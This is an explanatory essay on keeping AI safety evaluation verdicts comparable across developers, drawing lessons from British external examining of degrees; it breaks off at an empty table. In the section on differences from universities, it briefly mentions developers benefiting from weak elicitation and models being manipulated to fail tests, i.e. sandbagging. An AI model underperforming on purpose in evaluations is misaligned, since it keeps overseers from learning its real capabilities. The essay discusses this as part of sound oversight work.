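# Keeping AI safety evaluation standards comparable across competing developers

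## What a passed safety evaluation is, and how universities check each other's degrees

A safety evaluation tests or reviews an AI model, or the safeguards and practices around it, to help judge whether the model is safe enough to train further, use or release. The companies that develop the most capable models evaluate their own models, and increasingly let outsiders run some of the evaluations or check the results. A pass means that the model or its safeguards were judged to meet the stated standard. For a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer networks, a model usually passes by scoring below a limit, meaning it did the task too badly to cause much worry.

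Each developer largely writes its own standard and picks its own tests, so a pass at one company can mean a different level of safety from a pass at another. Readers can't tell this from the word "pass" alone. Verdicts are comparable when the same verdict means the same level of safety, regardless of the developer or the year.

British universities have had a version of this problem since the 1830s. They award their own degrees, mark their own students' work and compete with one another, but have long promised that a degree of a given grade means much the same wherever the student earned it. They rely mainly on external examining to keep that promise: an academic from another university checks a course's assessments, marking and standards. Official inquiries have studied this system over many years, and some of its failures are well documented. People who design checks on AI developers can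 learn from both the inquiries and the failures.

### The links in a pass

A pass is the result of a series of choices. The first is a threshold, the level of ability or risk at which a developer's own rules, or the law, require stronger safeguards or a halt. Someone then picks a test relevant to that threshold and a test setup, the conditions under which the model takes the test, including its instructions and tools, the number of attempts, the computing budget, and whether the safeguards are on. People have to judge what the resulting score is evidence of, since a low score may come from a weak model or a badly run test. A verdict rule turns that judgement into a pass or a fail, and managers then decide what to do with the model.

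*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025 by the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, describes how outside testers handled most of these links at the time. The institute's staff began with risk models, which describe how an ability could lead to real harm, and were starting to derive thresholds from them. They wanted to define in advance which results would count as crossing each threshold, but had not yet done so. Their tests included sets of questions that software can mark, long sessions in which specialists probe a model by hand, and studies comparing how well people do a task with and without the model's help. They also had the model work alone with tools, often on "capture the flag" challenges, where it scores by finding an item hidden in a target computer system.

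The institute had more trouble with elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. A tester can reword the instructions, adjust the model's settings, train it further on similar tasks, bypass its safeguards, or run it in software that gives it tools and lets it try again. The institute used all of these methods and still thought it was far from being able to claim that it could get as much out of a model as a determined attacker might. Because time was short before a release, its staff also had to decide how much elicitation to do for each model, and they recognised that this choice affects any comparison between models.

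In an invented case, two companies, Alder and Birch, each announce that their new model has passed its safety evaluation for hacking.

| Link | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The model can break into a small firm's network with no human help | The model gives a skilled attacker substantial help |
| Test | 40 hacking puzzles | Three days of probing by six security specialists |
| Test setup | One attempt per puzzle, basic tools, safeguards on | Unlimited attempts, purpose-built tools, safeguards off |
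| Score | 12 puzzles solved (30%) | "Minor help" at all five stages of an attack |
| Judgement of the evidence | Staff read every failure as lack of ability | Staff trace some failures to a broken tool and repeat those sessions |
| Verdict rule | Pass if the score is below 50% | A committee weighs all the evidence and votes |
| Decision | Release to everyone | Release to vetted customers only |

Both announcements are true, but a customer or minister cannot tell from them which model is safer. Knowing the two scores would not help much, because they are on different scales and measure different things.

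A single link, such as the number of attempts allowed per puzzle, can reverse a verdict. Suppose Alder's model has a 30% chance of solving any given puzzle each time it tries. With one attempt per puzzle, it should score about 30%, which is a pass. If it gets ten independent attempts and a puzzle counts as solved when any of them works, the expected score rises to 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, and the same model fails the evaluation on the same puzzles. If instead the model always solves 12 of the puzzles and never solves the other 28, ten attempts still give 30%. Someone who sees only the published figure cannot tell which case applies, and the difference matters a great deal if real attackers can try as often as they like.

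Developers do most of the testing themselves. The outside evaluators are nonprofit groups, commercial firms and government institutes. A few of them now work as embedded evaluators, with continuing access close to an employee's, on terms agreed with each developer. The AI Security Institute thought the science "too nascent" for independent evaluations to certify that a system is safe, and saw them instead as a way to check companies' claims and encourage better effort. That judgement is about two years old and the tests have developed since, but developers can still make the choices in the table for themselves where their rules do not settle them.

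### What an external examiner does

British honours degrees are classed as first, upper second (2:1), lower second (2:2) or third. Like the verdict of a safety evaluation, the class is the result of several steps. *Bachelors’ degree classification algorithms* (2025), from England's higher education regulator, the Office for Students, sets out three stages. Academics mark each piece of work, the university combines those marks into a mark for each module (a unit of the course), and the university then uses a degree algorithm, a rule it chooses itself, to turn the module marks into a class.

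The external examiner is mostly involved in the first two stages. The university being examined chooses and pays the examiner and receives the report. Brown, in *Comparability of degree standards?*, describes examiners as employees of the institution they check, and answerable to it. According to Bloxham and Price (2015), in *External examining*, examiners mainly approve the examinations and other tasks set for students, then check a sample of the students' work. They read the sample to see whether the department's own markers applied the criteria properly and whether moderation, the department's check on marks already given, worked.

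According to Brown, the national code of 2004 called for examiners to report on whether the standards set for the award were appropriate, whether assessment was rigorous and fair, how well the students performed, and any good practice worth passing on. It also called for comparisons with standards at other universities, but only "where appropriate".

External examiners see less of students' work than they used to. Four academics debate the system in Times Higher Education's *External examining is failing to uphold UK standards. Discuss*. One of them is Thom Brooks, a professor at Durham. Early in his career, examiners could read all the relevant examination papers and challenge individual marks. Universities then grew but kept the examiner's fee and hours about the same. Examiners now receive a representative sample, and they cannot fairly change one student's mark when they haven't read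 the other students' work. For most work, they can only change every mark in the module or none, and Brooks reports that they mostly change none.

The examination board is the meeting where the department settles its results. Brooks remembers it as a significant event, where the department agreed degree classes with the external examiner in the room and colleagues took away advice on their teaching. Where a formula now fixes the class and the board has no discretion, the meeting may not include any discussion of standards, and the examiner need not attend in person.

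The examiner then writes a report, which goes up through the university's committees. Clare Peddie of the University of St Andrews, another of the four, counts about 150 reports a year there from 130 examiners. Few outsiders read them. The National Union of Students surveyed 869 students for the Higher Education Academy's *A review of external examining arrangements across the UK* (2015), and 9% had seen one. An examiner with a serious concern can go further. Under the University of Westminster's *Academic Regulations 2026/27*, for example, examiners may write confidentially to the vice-chancellor, who heads the university. If they believe a programme's standards are failing systematically and have used up the internal procedures, they may take the matter to the regulator or a professional body.

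This leaves it unclear whether examiners are checking the level that students reach or whether the department set, marked and moderated the work by proper procedure. The Higher Education Academy calls the first academic standards and the second quality standards. In its survey, 43% of examiners saw their role as largely that of a "process checker", but only 13% of the senior university quality officers who commission the checks saw it that way. A department can follow every procedure and still give a 2:1 for work that would earn a 2:2 elsewhere. In AI, an evaluator may likewise confirm that Alder ran its 40 puzzles exactly as its rules require without learning how Alder's pass compares with Birch's.

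### Two centuries of examining and forty years of inquiries

The University of Durham, founded in 1832, brought in examiners from Oxford to assure the public that its degrees were of a similar standard. Other new universities also lacked a reputation, so they copied the practice to benefit from the reputations of established ones. The polytechnics, the next large group of new institutions, worked under tighter control. The Council for National Academic Awards, set up in 1964, awarded the degrees that polytechnics and similar colleges taught from 1965 to 1992. According to Brown, it sent panels of academics, many from existing universities, to inspect each proposed course and judge whether its standard suited the award. It later moved from approving single courses to accrediting whole institutions. In 1992 the government let the polytechnics become universities and abolished the council. Standards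 then depended on each university's own controls, external examiners and periodic reviews by a national agency.

Official claims about what external examining can do have become more modest. In 1985 the Lindop committee, reporting on the polytechnics and colleges, thought that external validation and external examining together could keep any institution's degrees from falling below a minimum standard. It also warned that if any institution could confer its own degrees, the public might stop believing that they were broadly comparable. The vice-chancellors' code of practice of 1986 put comparability between universities "first and most important" among the system's purposes. Both documents were written when the sector was smaller and more uniform. By 1994 the education secretary, John Patten, was asking for more attention to "broad comparability", after hearing complaints in Malaysia and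 Singapore about some British universities' ventures there.

Sir Ron Dearing's 1997 inquiry proposed a national pool of accredited examiners, consistent training, and an archive of students' scripts to help examiners keep standards steady over time. In 2006 the Quality Assurance Agency, which reviews British universities, wrote in a passage Brown reproduces that "it cannot be assumed" that students with the same class of degree have reached similar standards. It applied this to students of different subjects, whether at the same university or not, and to students of the same subject at different universities. External examiners were meant to keep standards comparable in the latter case.

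A parliamentary committee took up the point in 2009. One member asked whether a 2:1 in history from Oxford Brookes University was equivalent to a 2:1 from the University of Oxford, and how anyone would know. Oxford Brookes's vice-chancellor replied that in general there was very little equivalence, or overlap, between the two. The committee concluded that the examining system needed repair and recommended that the Quality Assurance Agency take charge of "consistent, national standards". In 2011 the universities' own review, chaired by Dame Janet Finch, recommended much more limited changes: clearer criteria for appointing examiners, better induction, a common core to their reports, and a right for students to read them. It also conceded that examiners could not guarantee strict comparability between programmes. Bloxham and Price show that the national code of 2012 was similarly limited. It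 asked examiners for an informed view of how standards compare with similar awards "of which they have experience".

In 2015 the Higher Education Academy reviewed whether the Finch reforms had taken hold and whether the system protected standards. Its findings on the reforms were encouraging, but the evidence on standards conflicted. Of the 602 examiners who responded, 88% thought the system could be relied on to assure that standards were right, as did 97% of the quality officers. However, studies had repeatedly found academics marking differently while believing that they shared a standard. These studies deserve more weight than the survey, because respondents could not have noticed the problem from their own marking alone.

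The latest full review came from the Quality Assurance Agency in 2022. The agency surveyed 44 institutions and more than 100 examiners and senior quality staff, and held roundtables with 170 people. *What external examiners do and why it matters*, by the agency's chief executive, Stott, summarises the results. Universities valued the outside challenge, but the role was often ill defined, examiners applied standards inconsistently, and many complained of poor pay and little support from their own employers. The agency responded with a set of agreed principles.

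Much of this repeats earlier reviews. Dearing wanted a pool of accredited examiners in 1997, and Brooks proposes a college of accredited examiners nearly three decades later. Bloxham and Price, writing before the last two reviews, attributed the repetition to inquiries that kept fixing protocols, which are easy to fix, without asking whether examiners understand a common standard and can apply it consistently. Someone designing a scheme for AI could make the same mistake, because rules about who may evaluate and what goes in the report are much easier to write than a standard that different evaluators will interpret the same way.

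### Where external examining stands in 2026

External examining has weak official standing in England. Bloxham and Price could still call it mandatory in 2015, but the Office for Students stated in November 2025 that its position "continues to be" that using external examiners is not a regulatory requirement. It also saw a chance for universities to rethink their checks and cut costs. The Office for Students' *Regulatory framework* instead sets required outcomes. Assessment must be valid and reliable, and awards must be credible, both when a university grants them and compared with those it granted before. The regulator also noted that external examiners mostly look at modules, so a degree algorithm can still produce the wrong degree class from sound marks.

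The UK government's *Post-16 Education and Skills white paper*, published in October 2025, committed ministers to assess "the merits of the sector continuing to use the external examining system", gather evidence on whether it works, and consider how far rising grades reflect an erosion of standards. The results are meant to inform the regulator's reform of the power to award degrees.

The Office for Students, the universities' regulator, told its board in February 2026 that universities had made progress on standards in general but that the substantive concerns of the 2015 review remain (*Report from the Quality Assessment Committee*, 2026). The committee had discussed how well external examining works, but the regulator withheld that part from publication.

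The question that ministers raised in 2025 appears to be still open, and policy since then has concentrated on other things. The skills minister's letter to universities of 25 June 2026, *Higher education student outcomes and quality* (Smith, 2026), covers quality ratings for every provider, fee increases tied to those ratings, and limits on recruitment where quality is low, but does not mention external examining. *OfS pushes in-person exams to ‘protect sector’s reputation’* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that in November the regulator issued guidance on valid assessment now that students have AI, and urged universities to consider returning to in-person and closed-book exams.

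Scotland's new quality framework, however, requires external examiners, as Peddie points out, and examiners often work across the borders between the UK nations and in Ireland. Stott warns that if England left the system, it would shrink the pool of experienced examiners for everyone else and upset the professional bodies that rely on examiners' reports to accredit courses.

### The case for keeping it

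Peddie calls the system low-cost, deeply embedded and internationally respected, and roughly calculates that between 10,000 and 15,000 academics examine for other universities each year. They typically receive a small fee, and they do it because their own departments need external examiners too. They work while the results are still provisional, so corrections can benefit current students. An inspectorate would cost more and would usually inspect after the event.

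Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who writes alongside Peddie in Times Higher Education, bases the defence on expertise. Physicists can judge physics and musicians can judge music, each on the subject's own terms, and he expects any uniform national measure to be less reliable than the judgement it is meant to check. The third argument is about trust, and Stott reports that international audiences in the 2022 review regarded external examining as an important extra layer of assurance.

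Of these arguments, expertise is the hardest to dispute, because nobody has proposed a way to judge a dissertation without someone who knows the subject. The cost is low, but partly because the check is thin. Brooks complains that universities still pay for the same few hours although the work has multiplied. Trust shows that people believe in the standards, which they might do even if the standards were unequal. Students also seem to believe in them less than foreign partners do, as only 40% of those surveyed in 2015 agreed that standards on their course were similar to those on comparable courses elsewhere. Even so, none of the four academics, including Brooks, wants to abolish external examiners. The phrase "best we've got", which appeared in Times Higher Education's *Risk of ‘standardisation’ as ministers mull progression measures* (2025), probably captures the sector's mood.

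### How far the comparison with AI developers goes

Universities and AI developers share several features that make it hard to keep standards comparable. Both set their own standards while competing with others that do the same. Brown observes that in a commercial market one legitimate response to competition is to lower quality while holding the price, and a developer in a hurry to release is similarly tempted to accept an easier evaluation. Universities and developers both need expert judgement, because no answer key can determine what a dissertation is worth or whether a model's help would matter to a real attacker. Members of each group also share a reputation. British universities recruit abroad partly on the reputation of British degrees in general, and a serious accident with a model that had passed its evaluation would cast doubt on every other developer's pass.

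The developers' task may be easier in one respect, because a pass depends on a single threshold, whereas universities try to keep several grade boundaries comparable across every subject. Peter Main, an emeritus physicist at King's College London, thinks an absolute standard for degree classes is unattainable even within one subject. But he thinks a minimum standard is quite possible, since accrediting bodies in medicine and engineering already define one. Bloxham and Price are less sure that a minimum is easier to agree on than the line between two grades.

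Universities have far more peers to check them than AI developers do. The official analysis of English degree results covers 142 universities, and a history department looking for an examiner can ask many others, most of which lose nothing if it does well. Only a handful of companies develop the most capable AI models, and their true peers are direct rivals, who would gain from delaying a competitor's release and from seeing its best methods. Developers therefore mostly can't rely on the exchange of favours that makes external examining cheap, so their evaluators have to come from elsewhere and someone has to fund them. Statistics are also less useful for AI, because a regulator can spot one university whose grades have drifted away from those of 141 others, but with only five or six developers it has little to measure an outlier against.

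Degree courses also change more slowly than AI models. A course runs for years with modest changes, so examiners can learn what its marks mean, whereas a model may have a successor within months and may itself change after release. The AI Security Institute listed events after which a model might need a new test: a significant update, a new tool such as web search, a service that lets customers train the model further, or an outsider's discovery of a better way to draw out its abilities. At the time, its quicker tests took one to two weeks from start to finish and the most thorough took several weeks, a large part of the time a model stays at the frontier.

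The most awkward difference is who or what takes the examination. A university teaches its students, but the students write the papers, and one student's failure does the university little harm. A developer builds the model, usually runs the tests, and makes money from the release that a pass permits. The scoring is also reversed, because a low score passes on a test of dangerous abilities. A developer that makes little effort at elicitation therefore gets the result it hoped for, whereas a student who makes no effort gets a low mark, and the error is on the cautious side. The institute also raised the possibility of someone manipulating a model to fail particular tests, so that its score would no longer reflect what it can do. An evaluator of AI therefore has to find out how hard the developer and the model tried to score well, and external examiners have almost no experience of that task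 to share.

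## Writing the standard and getting evaluators to apply it alike

Anyone who wants Alder's pass to mean the same as Birch's needs a standard that both companies share, and has to decide how many lines it should draw. A minimum standard draws one, and the work either meets it or doesn't. A graded scale, such as the classes of a British honours degree, draws several. The universities' own review of 2011, having given up on strict comparability, put its hopes in the minimum. As Bloxham and Price recount, it expected a consensus on "threshold" standards, the least a graduate must achieve. (In AI the word works the other way round, since a model passes by staying below its threshold.)

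The argument for setting only a minimum standard is that institutions value different things. One history department may prize archival work while another prizes theory, and a shared graded scale would force them to agree on how much each is worth. They can agree more easily on what every history graduate should have learned.

A single minimum standard produces fewer hard cases than several grade boundaries, though Bloxham and Price are right to doubt that it makes those cases any easier. Most British universities put their boundaries at 40, 50, 60 and 70 out of 100. If a marker can be five marks out in either direction, any work that deserves between 35 and 75 could end up on the wrong side of a boundary. If only the pass mark of 40 matters, only work that deserves between 35 and 45 is at risk, and most students do better than that.

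AI evaluators would gain less from this, because they spend most of their time on new models that may be close to a threshold. They would still have fewer thresholds to agree on. The 2025 versions of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the nonprofit evaluator METR, list twelve developers with published safety policies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each use at least two levels for chemical and biological weapons alone, and the levels don't match. One shared threshold, set at the point where a model needs strong safeguards, would give a customer or minister most of what they need, and the companies could keep finer levels for their own planning.

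### The same work in front of six examiners

Setting a standard is of little use if the people who apply it see different things in the same work. *External peer review of assessment* (Bloxham, Hudson and colleagues, 2015) tested this with 24 experienced external examiners from 20 British universities, six each in chemistry, history, psychology and nursing. A week before an interview, each examiner received five assignments typical of their subject, all of which earlier markers had placed on the border between a 2:1 and a 2:2. The researchers withheld those marks, the year and place of study, and how much the work counted towards the module, but gave everyone except the chemists the assessment criteria.

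In the interview, the examiner compared five assignments, three at a time, and explained how two of them were alike and differed from the third. Going through all ten combinations brought out the qualities the examiner used to tell good work from bad. Psychologists call this a repertory grid, and the researchers used it because people find it hard to state such qualities when asked directly. The examiner then ranked the five assignments on each quality and gave each assignment an overall grade.

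In *External examiners' understanding and use of academic standards*, the official report on the same project, Bloxham and Price (2014) compare how examiners ranked the 20 assignments. Only one assignment got the same rank from all six examiners in its subject. Nine were ranked best or joint best by one examiner and worst or joint worst by another. Bloxham and colleagues reproduce one completed grid in which a history examiner gave three of the five assignments a first, although earlier markers had put all five on the border between a 2:1 and a 2:2.

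If six people ranked five assignments in random order, without ties, the probability that a given assignment would come top of at least one list and bottom of at least one other is 1 − 2(4/5)⁶ + (3/5)⁶, or about 52%. By chance alone, we would expect this for about ten of the 20 assignments, and it happened for nine with the real examiners.

This result is less damning than it looks, because the researchers had chosen work of nearly equal standing, which anyone would rank almost at random. The examiners also lacked context that they normally have, the researchers didn't intend the grading to be exact, and only six people judged each set. Bloxham and Price themselves warn against drawing wider conclusions about consistency within a subject.

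The study is most useful for showing how the disagreement arose. The 24 examiners named 37 different qualities, and each used between three and ten. They agreed most on surface matters such as grammar and citation. When two examiners named the same quality, they often meant different things by it and ranked the assignments differently. For example, two examiners in the same subject both valued an academic style, but one contrasted it with weak evaluation of the evidence and the other with casual, story-like language. Both would have accepted a written criterion asking for "a clear academic style", and it would not have changed the marks either of them gave.

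The researchers also had the examiners map where their standards came from. Most pointed to official documents or to something they had internalised, and few pointed to students' work. Examiners said they had little opportunity to find out how their standards compared with those of others in the subject. Some applied the standards of the university they were visiting, and others applied their own. An AI evaluator could likewise apply either the developer's published threshold or a common one, and whoever designs the scheme should decide which before the evaluators start.

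Adding more judges, a natural response to inconsistency, can make it worse. SEDA's *Most assessment involves unreliable professional judgement* (2024) recounts studies that a president of the British Psychological Society ran on marking in his own degree programme. Second markers made the marks less consistent, and external markers made them much less so, because each brought a new standard. The account is second-hand and gives no figures, but it fits the repertory grid findings.

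A panel helps when its members make independent mistakes. If each of three evaluators is wrong one time in five, a majority vote is wrong about one time in ten (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104). But when evaluators disagree about what the standard means, the verdict depends on which interpretation most members of that particular panel hold.

### What writing more down can do

British universities have mostly responded to worries about standards by writing more of them down, in national qualification frameworks, statements of what each subject should cover, descriptions of first-class work, and criteria for individual assignments. *Calibration Standards*, from Advance HE, the body that supports teaching in British universities, calls this an important step but finds that a shared interpretation is "a very different matter". It cites a national quality council's 1997 conclusion that criteria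 and mark schemes, however carefully used, can't replace contact between assessors and familiarity with examples.

Australian universities had a similar experience. Many subjects there now have written minimum outcomes, which supporters expected to make outside reviewers more objective. But Bloxham and colleagues cite a large trial of peer review between Australian universities in which most participating academics did not know the language of the official reference points.

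Bloxham and Price are more persuaded by the view that academics form a standard as they mark and argue together, and that much of it is tacit. On this view, more precise wording has limited value, because the next reader interprets the new words through their own experience. They associate official quality assurance with the view that a standard is fixed and exists apart from the people who use it, so inconsistency calls for better wording or training.

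The second view fits degrees better than it fits AI, because a 2:1 is partly whatever competent examiners agree it is. Whether a model would help an amateur make a weapon is a question of fact, even when nobody can test it directly, so evaluators could all agree and still be wrong. AI evaluators therefore need both to agree with one another and to have some way to check their shared judgement against what models turn out to do.

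### Three definitions of one danger

The developers' own thresholds contain many words like "clear" and "excellent". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) all define a level at which a model gives dangerous help with biological or chemical weapons.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
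| Version | July 2026 | May 2026 | April 2026 |
| Name of the level | Non-novel weapons production | Tier 2 | Uplift level 1 |
| Who gets the help | People with "basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree | "Novice actors" with a basic relevant technical background | "Low to medium resourced actors" |
| How much help | "Significantly help" | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | "Uplift in reference scenarios" |
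| Compared with | No baseline in the definition | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | A world without generative AI |
| Result | They create or obtain weapons, and deploy them, with potential for catastrophic damage | They create known biological or chemical threats | "Additional expected harm at severe scale" |

The three thresholds differ even before anyone weighs the evidence. A model that helps a graduate make a dangerous agent but not deploy it could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's, which also requires help with deployment. A computer science graduate has the basic technical background that Anthropic specifies, but perhaps not the relevant background that OpenAI specifies. Google classifies people by resources rather than skill, so a rich amateur and a poor specialist may fall into different categories. Google's definition also covers radiological and nuclear threats.

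The result also depends on the baseline. An evaluator who compares the model with the search engines of 2021 will credit it with more added help than one who compares it with the AI tools anybody can use today. Anthropic's definition for known weapons leaves the choice of baseline to the evaluator. Its separate threshold for novel weapons sets the baseline as a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

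Careful readers could also disagree about a single company's wording, such as "significantly help." Suppose 200 science graduates attempt a harmless stand-in for part of the work. Of the 100 who use only search engines, 10 succeed, compared with 16 of the 100 who also have the model. One reader might say the model significantly helped, since 60% more people succeeded. Another might say it didn't, since 84 out of 100 still failed. A statistician might also say it didn't, but because a gap this large could easily arise by chance in groups of 100.

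*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the company's policy, points out the same problem with OpenAI's definition, which could mean enabling 0.01% of novices to create a threat or all of them. OpenAI adds examples to each tier, but they overlap. The examples for the lowest tier include step-by-step guidance "with specific parameters" and help with common failures, while the examples for Tier 2 include information that "enables accurate and successful troubleshooting". If a test shows a model correctly fixing a common laboratory failure, an evaluator could justify either tier.

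Google's phrase can be read in two ways that lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000. This adds 0.001 × 10,000, or ten, expected deaths a year. A reader who thinks the expected harm itself must be severe will conclude that the model has not reached the level, while one who takes "severe scale" to describe the attack will conclude that it has.

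OpenAI's documents also differ over how much harm is at stake. The definition of Tier 2 has almost the same wording as that of the "High" level in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI (2026) still describes as the foundation of its approach. But the older document covers severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The newer one, which OpenAI wrote to meet legal requirements, includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses. Two evaluators using different documents could therefore disagree about how to classify an agent capable of killing 200 people.

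In April 2026, Anthropic reworded its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research after readers pointed out that part of it was ambiguous (Anthropic, 2026). Doubling the rate of progress could have meant either doubling the progress in what AI can do or making researchers twice as productive. Anthropic meant the former, and notes in its current policy that doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double progress.

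The companies acknowledge that their written standards leave room for interpretation. OpenAI calls the decision "a holistic judgment", and Google expects "some level of subjective analysis". Anthropic acknowledges that one party's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's, and would prefer third parties to decide which safety arguments are adequate. Third parties would be more independent than the companies, but two of them might also interpret the word "significantly" differently.

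Evaluators may also apply different burdens of proof. One may ask whether the evidence shows that a model has the dangerous ability, and another whether the evidence rules it out. When the evidence is weak, the same model passes under the first question and fails under the second. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over the line because it couldn't rule the ability out, as it did for hacking when it concluded from test results and expert assessments that it "cannot rule out" the highest level in its framework. How much evidence should count as crossing a line is itself a research question. Gupta (2026) proposes a framework for deciding this for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*.

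Better drafting could fix much of this. The drafters of a shared standard can name the baseline year, specify whether deployment counts, define the people who get the help, and state who carries the burden of proof. They could even specify a percentage of novices, although nobody could run the real experiment. But evaluators would still have to judge whether success at a harmless stand-in task means success with a weapon, and whether a model's advice was good enough to matter.

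### Calibration

Calibration trains the people who apply a standard instead of adding to its text. Advance HE bases its aim for calibration on the work of the Australian researcher Royce Sadler, who wanted academics to reach the same judgements as their calibrated colleagues without constant checking. In Sadler's model, a standard needs real examples of work and a discussion that ends by explaining why each example meets it.

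In the usual format, each person first judges the same set of work alone, so that a confident colleague can't sway the rest. The organiser then shows everyone the verdicts without names, so people can see how much they disagree, and a junior member can be the only dissenter without embarrassment. The group discusses the differences, usually in small groups and then all together, and tries to agree on the standard each piece has reached. It keeps some of the pieces as exemplars, with the agreed verdicts and the reasons for them, for later reference.

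Watty and colleagues developed this format in an Australian project on accounting degrees, which Bloxham and colleagues list among several trials of peer review between universities there. Participants worked with the official reference points for their subject, learned how their marking compared with other people's, and built up a shared view of a range of examples. According to Advance HE, academics liked the early projects, and some evidence suggested that their standards had moved closer together. But the projects were few and small, and nobody knew whether participants went on to mark differently at their own universities or how long any effect lasted.

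Advance HE borrowed the Australian format for its Degree Standards Project, which worked with academics in geography, music, law, chemistry and veterinary education. The project also tried blind review, in which three or four academics mark each piece without knowing its original grade or university. It used this mostly to examine the borders between a 2:2 and a 2:1 and between a 2:1 and a first. A department could then see whether several outsiders agreed with its marks, whereas an external examiner gives only one opinion and already knows the grade.

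Marks varied in every marking exercise in the project, and Advance HE admits to worrying about how the popular press would react to the range. The variation didn't generally follow the type of university, so newer universities didn't appear to be simply more lenient. Specialist knowledge affected judgements even within a subject. In law, for instance, it mattered whether a marker knew the law of trusts. It worked well to ask each group to name the three characteristics that mattered most in deciding a grade.

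Advance HE recommends at least 12 participants, preferably from many institutions, and a skilled subject specialist to lead the discussion. It suggests that blind review gives a department much more powerful feedback than an external examiner does, but the people making that claim ran the project. They acknowledge that it was too early to tell whether standards had become more consistent beyond the participants, and that finding out would take a well-funded study over several years. The blind reviews needed enormous preparation, and the work was very difficult to sustain because nobody had a duty to take part and it relied on a committed individual in each subject.

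The regulator has since used the word for a somewhat different purpose. Annex C of the Office for Students report of November 2025 describes a "calibration exercise" as one way for a university to show that its degree classes reflect what students achieved. Outside academics look at a student's work as a whole and decide whether it justifies the class. These academics should come from several types of institution. They may include current external examiners, but the university shouldn't rely on those alone. The regulator is unlikely to accept former external examiners because it wants a fresh view.

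Annex C gives no sample size, because what counts as representative depends on the university. The sample should include students just above and just below each class boundary, as well as students well inside each class. It should also cover every degree algorithm in use, each broad type of subject the university teaches, and any subject whose results differ materially from the rest. This is good advice on choosing cases, but Annex C doesn't specify how many academics should judge each student or how to measure their disagreement. A university could therefore follow it with judges who had never compared standards with one another.

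### The same exercise for AI evaluators

An AI version could use evidence files instead of essays. Each file would hold what an evaluator needs to reach a verdict: the tasks, a record of what the model did, the scores, the test setup, and notes on how hard the testers tried to improve the result. Alder's file would contain its 40 puzzles and every attempt at them. An organiser with no stake in the verdicts would remove the company and model names, although an experienced evaluator might still recognise a model from its writing style.

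Like the regulator's sample, the files should include results just below the threshold, just above it and well clear of it, from each main kind of test. Some should have known answers. The organiser could include an older model whose abilities became clear after release, or plant a fault such as the broken tool that spoiled some of Birch's sessions. This would require developers to keep the records. The regulator already expects English universities to retain appropriate records of students' assessed work for five years after a course ends.

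Four organisations could send three people each, which would meet Advance HE's minimum of 12 and show whether colleagues agree with each other more than with outsiders. Working alone, each person would judge every file against the same written threshold and record a pass or a fail, their confidence, and the three facts that influenced them most. The organiser would then display the verdicts without names.

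The evaluators should discuss what caused each disagreement, because different causes need different remedies. If two evaluators read "significantly help" differently, the group needs an exemplar or a better definition. If one of them missed the broken tool in the record, that person needs training. If they weighed the same weak evidence differently because one wanted proof of danger and the other wanted proof of safety, the people who wrote the standard have to decide which is right. Several months later, the same evaluators should judge a fresh set of files so the organiser can see whether agreement improved and lasted. The Degree Standards Project never had the money or time to check this.

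Secrecy makes this harder for AI than for essays. A detailed file on a biological test could help someone build a weapon, so the group might begin with files on hacking tests, or judge the biological files at a secure site. It would also need separate pools of judges, since expertise in computer security doesn't carry over to virology. Evaluators also have no duty to take part, but this is easier to solve, because whoever approves them could make regular attendance a condition of approval.

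Because the exercise uses a finished file, it can't show whether evaluators who agree about that file would have produced similar files if each had tested the model themselves.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose two evaluators judge 20 files.

| | Evaluator B: pass | Evaluator B: fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluator A: pass** | 14 | 2 |
| **Evaluator A: fail** | 2 | 2 |

They agree on 16 files out of 20, or 80%. But each of them passes 16 files and fails four, and two people who pass that many files will often agree by chance. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would pass a file with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both would fail it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so they would still agree 68% of the time.

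Cohen's kappa is a common statistic that corrects for this. It takes the agreement above chance and divides it by the most that was possible above chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The kappa for these two evaluators is a little over one-third.

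Six of the files received a fail from at least one evaluator, but only two received a fail from both. A would have stopped four models, and B would have let two of those through. The headline figure of 80% doesn't show this difference, and a developer free to choose its evaluator could gain a lot from knowing about it.

Kappa also has a weakness, because it depends on the mix of files. If the evaluators had jointly passed eight files and jointly failed eight, with the same four splits, agreement would still be 80%, but chance agreement would drop to 50% and kappa would rise to 0.6. An organiser could therefore raise kappa by adding clear fails, even if nobody judged any better. The organiser should publish the full table along with kappa, and compare years only when the files are equally hard and similarly mixed. With more than two evaluators, the table for each pair will show whether one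 organisation judges differently from the rest.

Twenty files are also too few for a firm conclusion. By the usual rough formula, the 95% range around this kappa runs from about −0.17 to 0.92, so the evaluators might agree no better than chance or very well. With 200 files and the same proportions, the range would narrow to about 0.20 to 0.55. No group of specialists will read 200 long files in a day or two, but they could judge shorter extracts, such as a single answer or a single attempt at a task, and keep the full files for the discussion.

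Automated graders, which are AI models that score other models' answers, could cover far more. An organiser can treat one as another judge, give it the same files, and calculate its kappa with each human evaluator. The grader has to agree with experts on the borderline cases and the fails, so a good result on harmless or easy files wouldn't be enough. If several evaluators use the same grader, they will also agree with one another wherever it is wrong. The files with known answers would catch some of those shared errors, provided nobody used them to build or adjust the grader.

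## Making one test mean the same for every developer's model

Evidence files can differ because a score depends on both the model and how someone ran the test. Before comparing Alder's score with Birch's, a reader needs to know that both companies kept the following conditions the same, or how those conditions differed.

| What to fix or disclose | How it can change the score |
|---|---|
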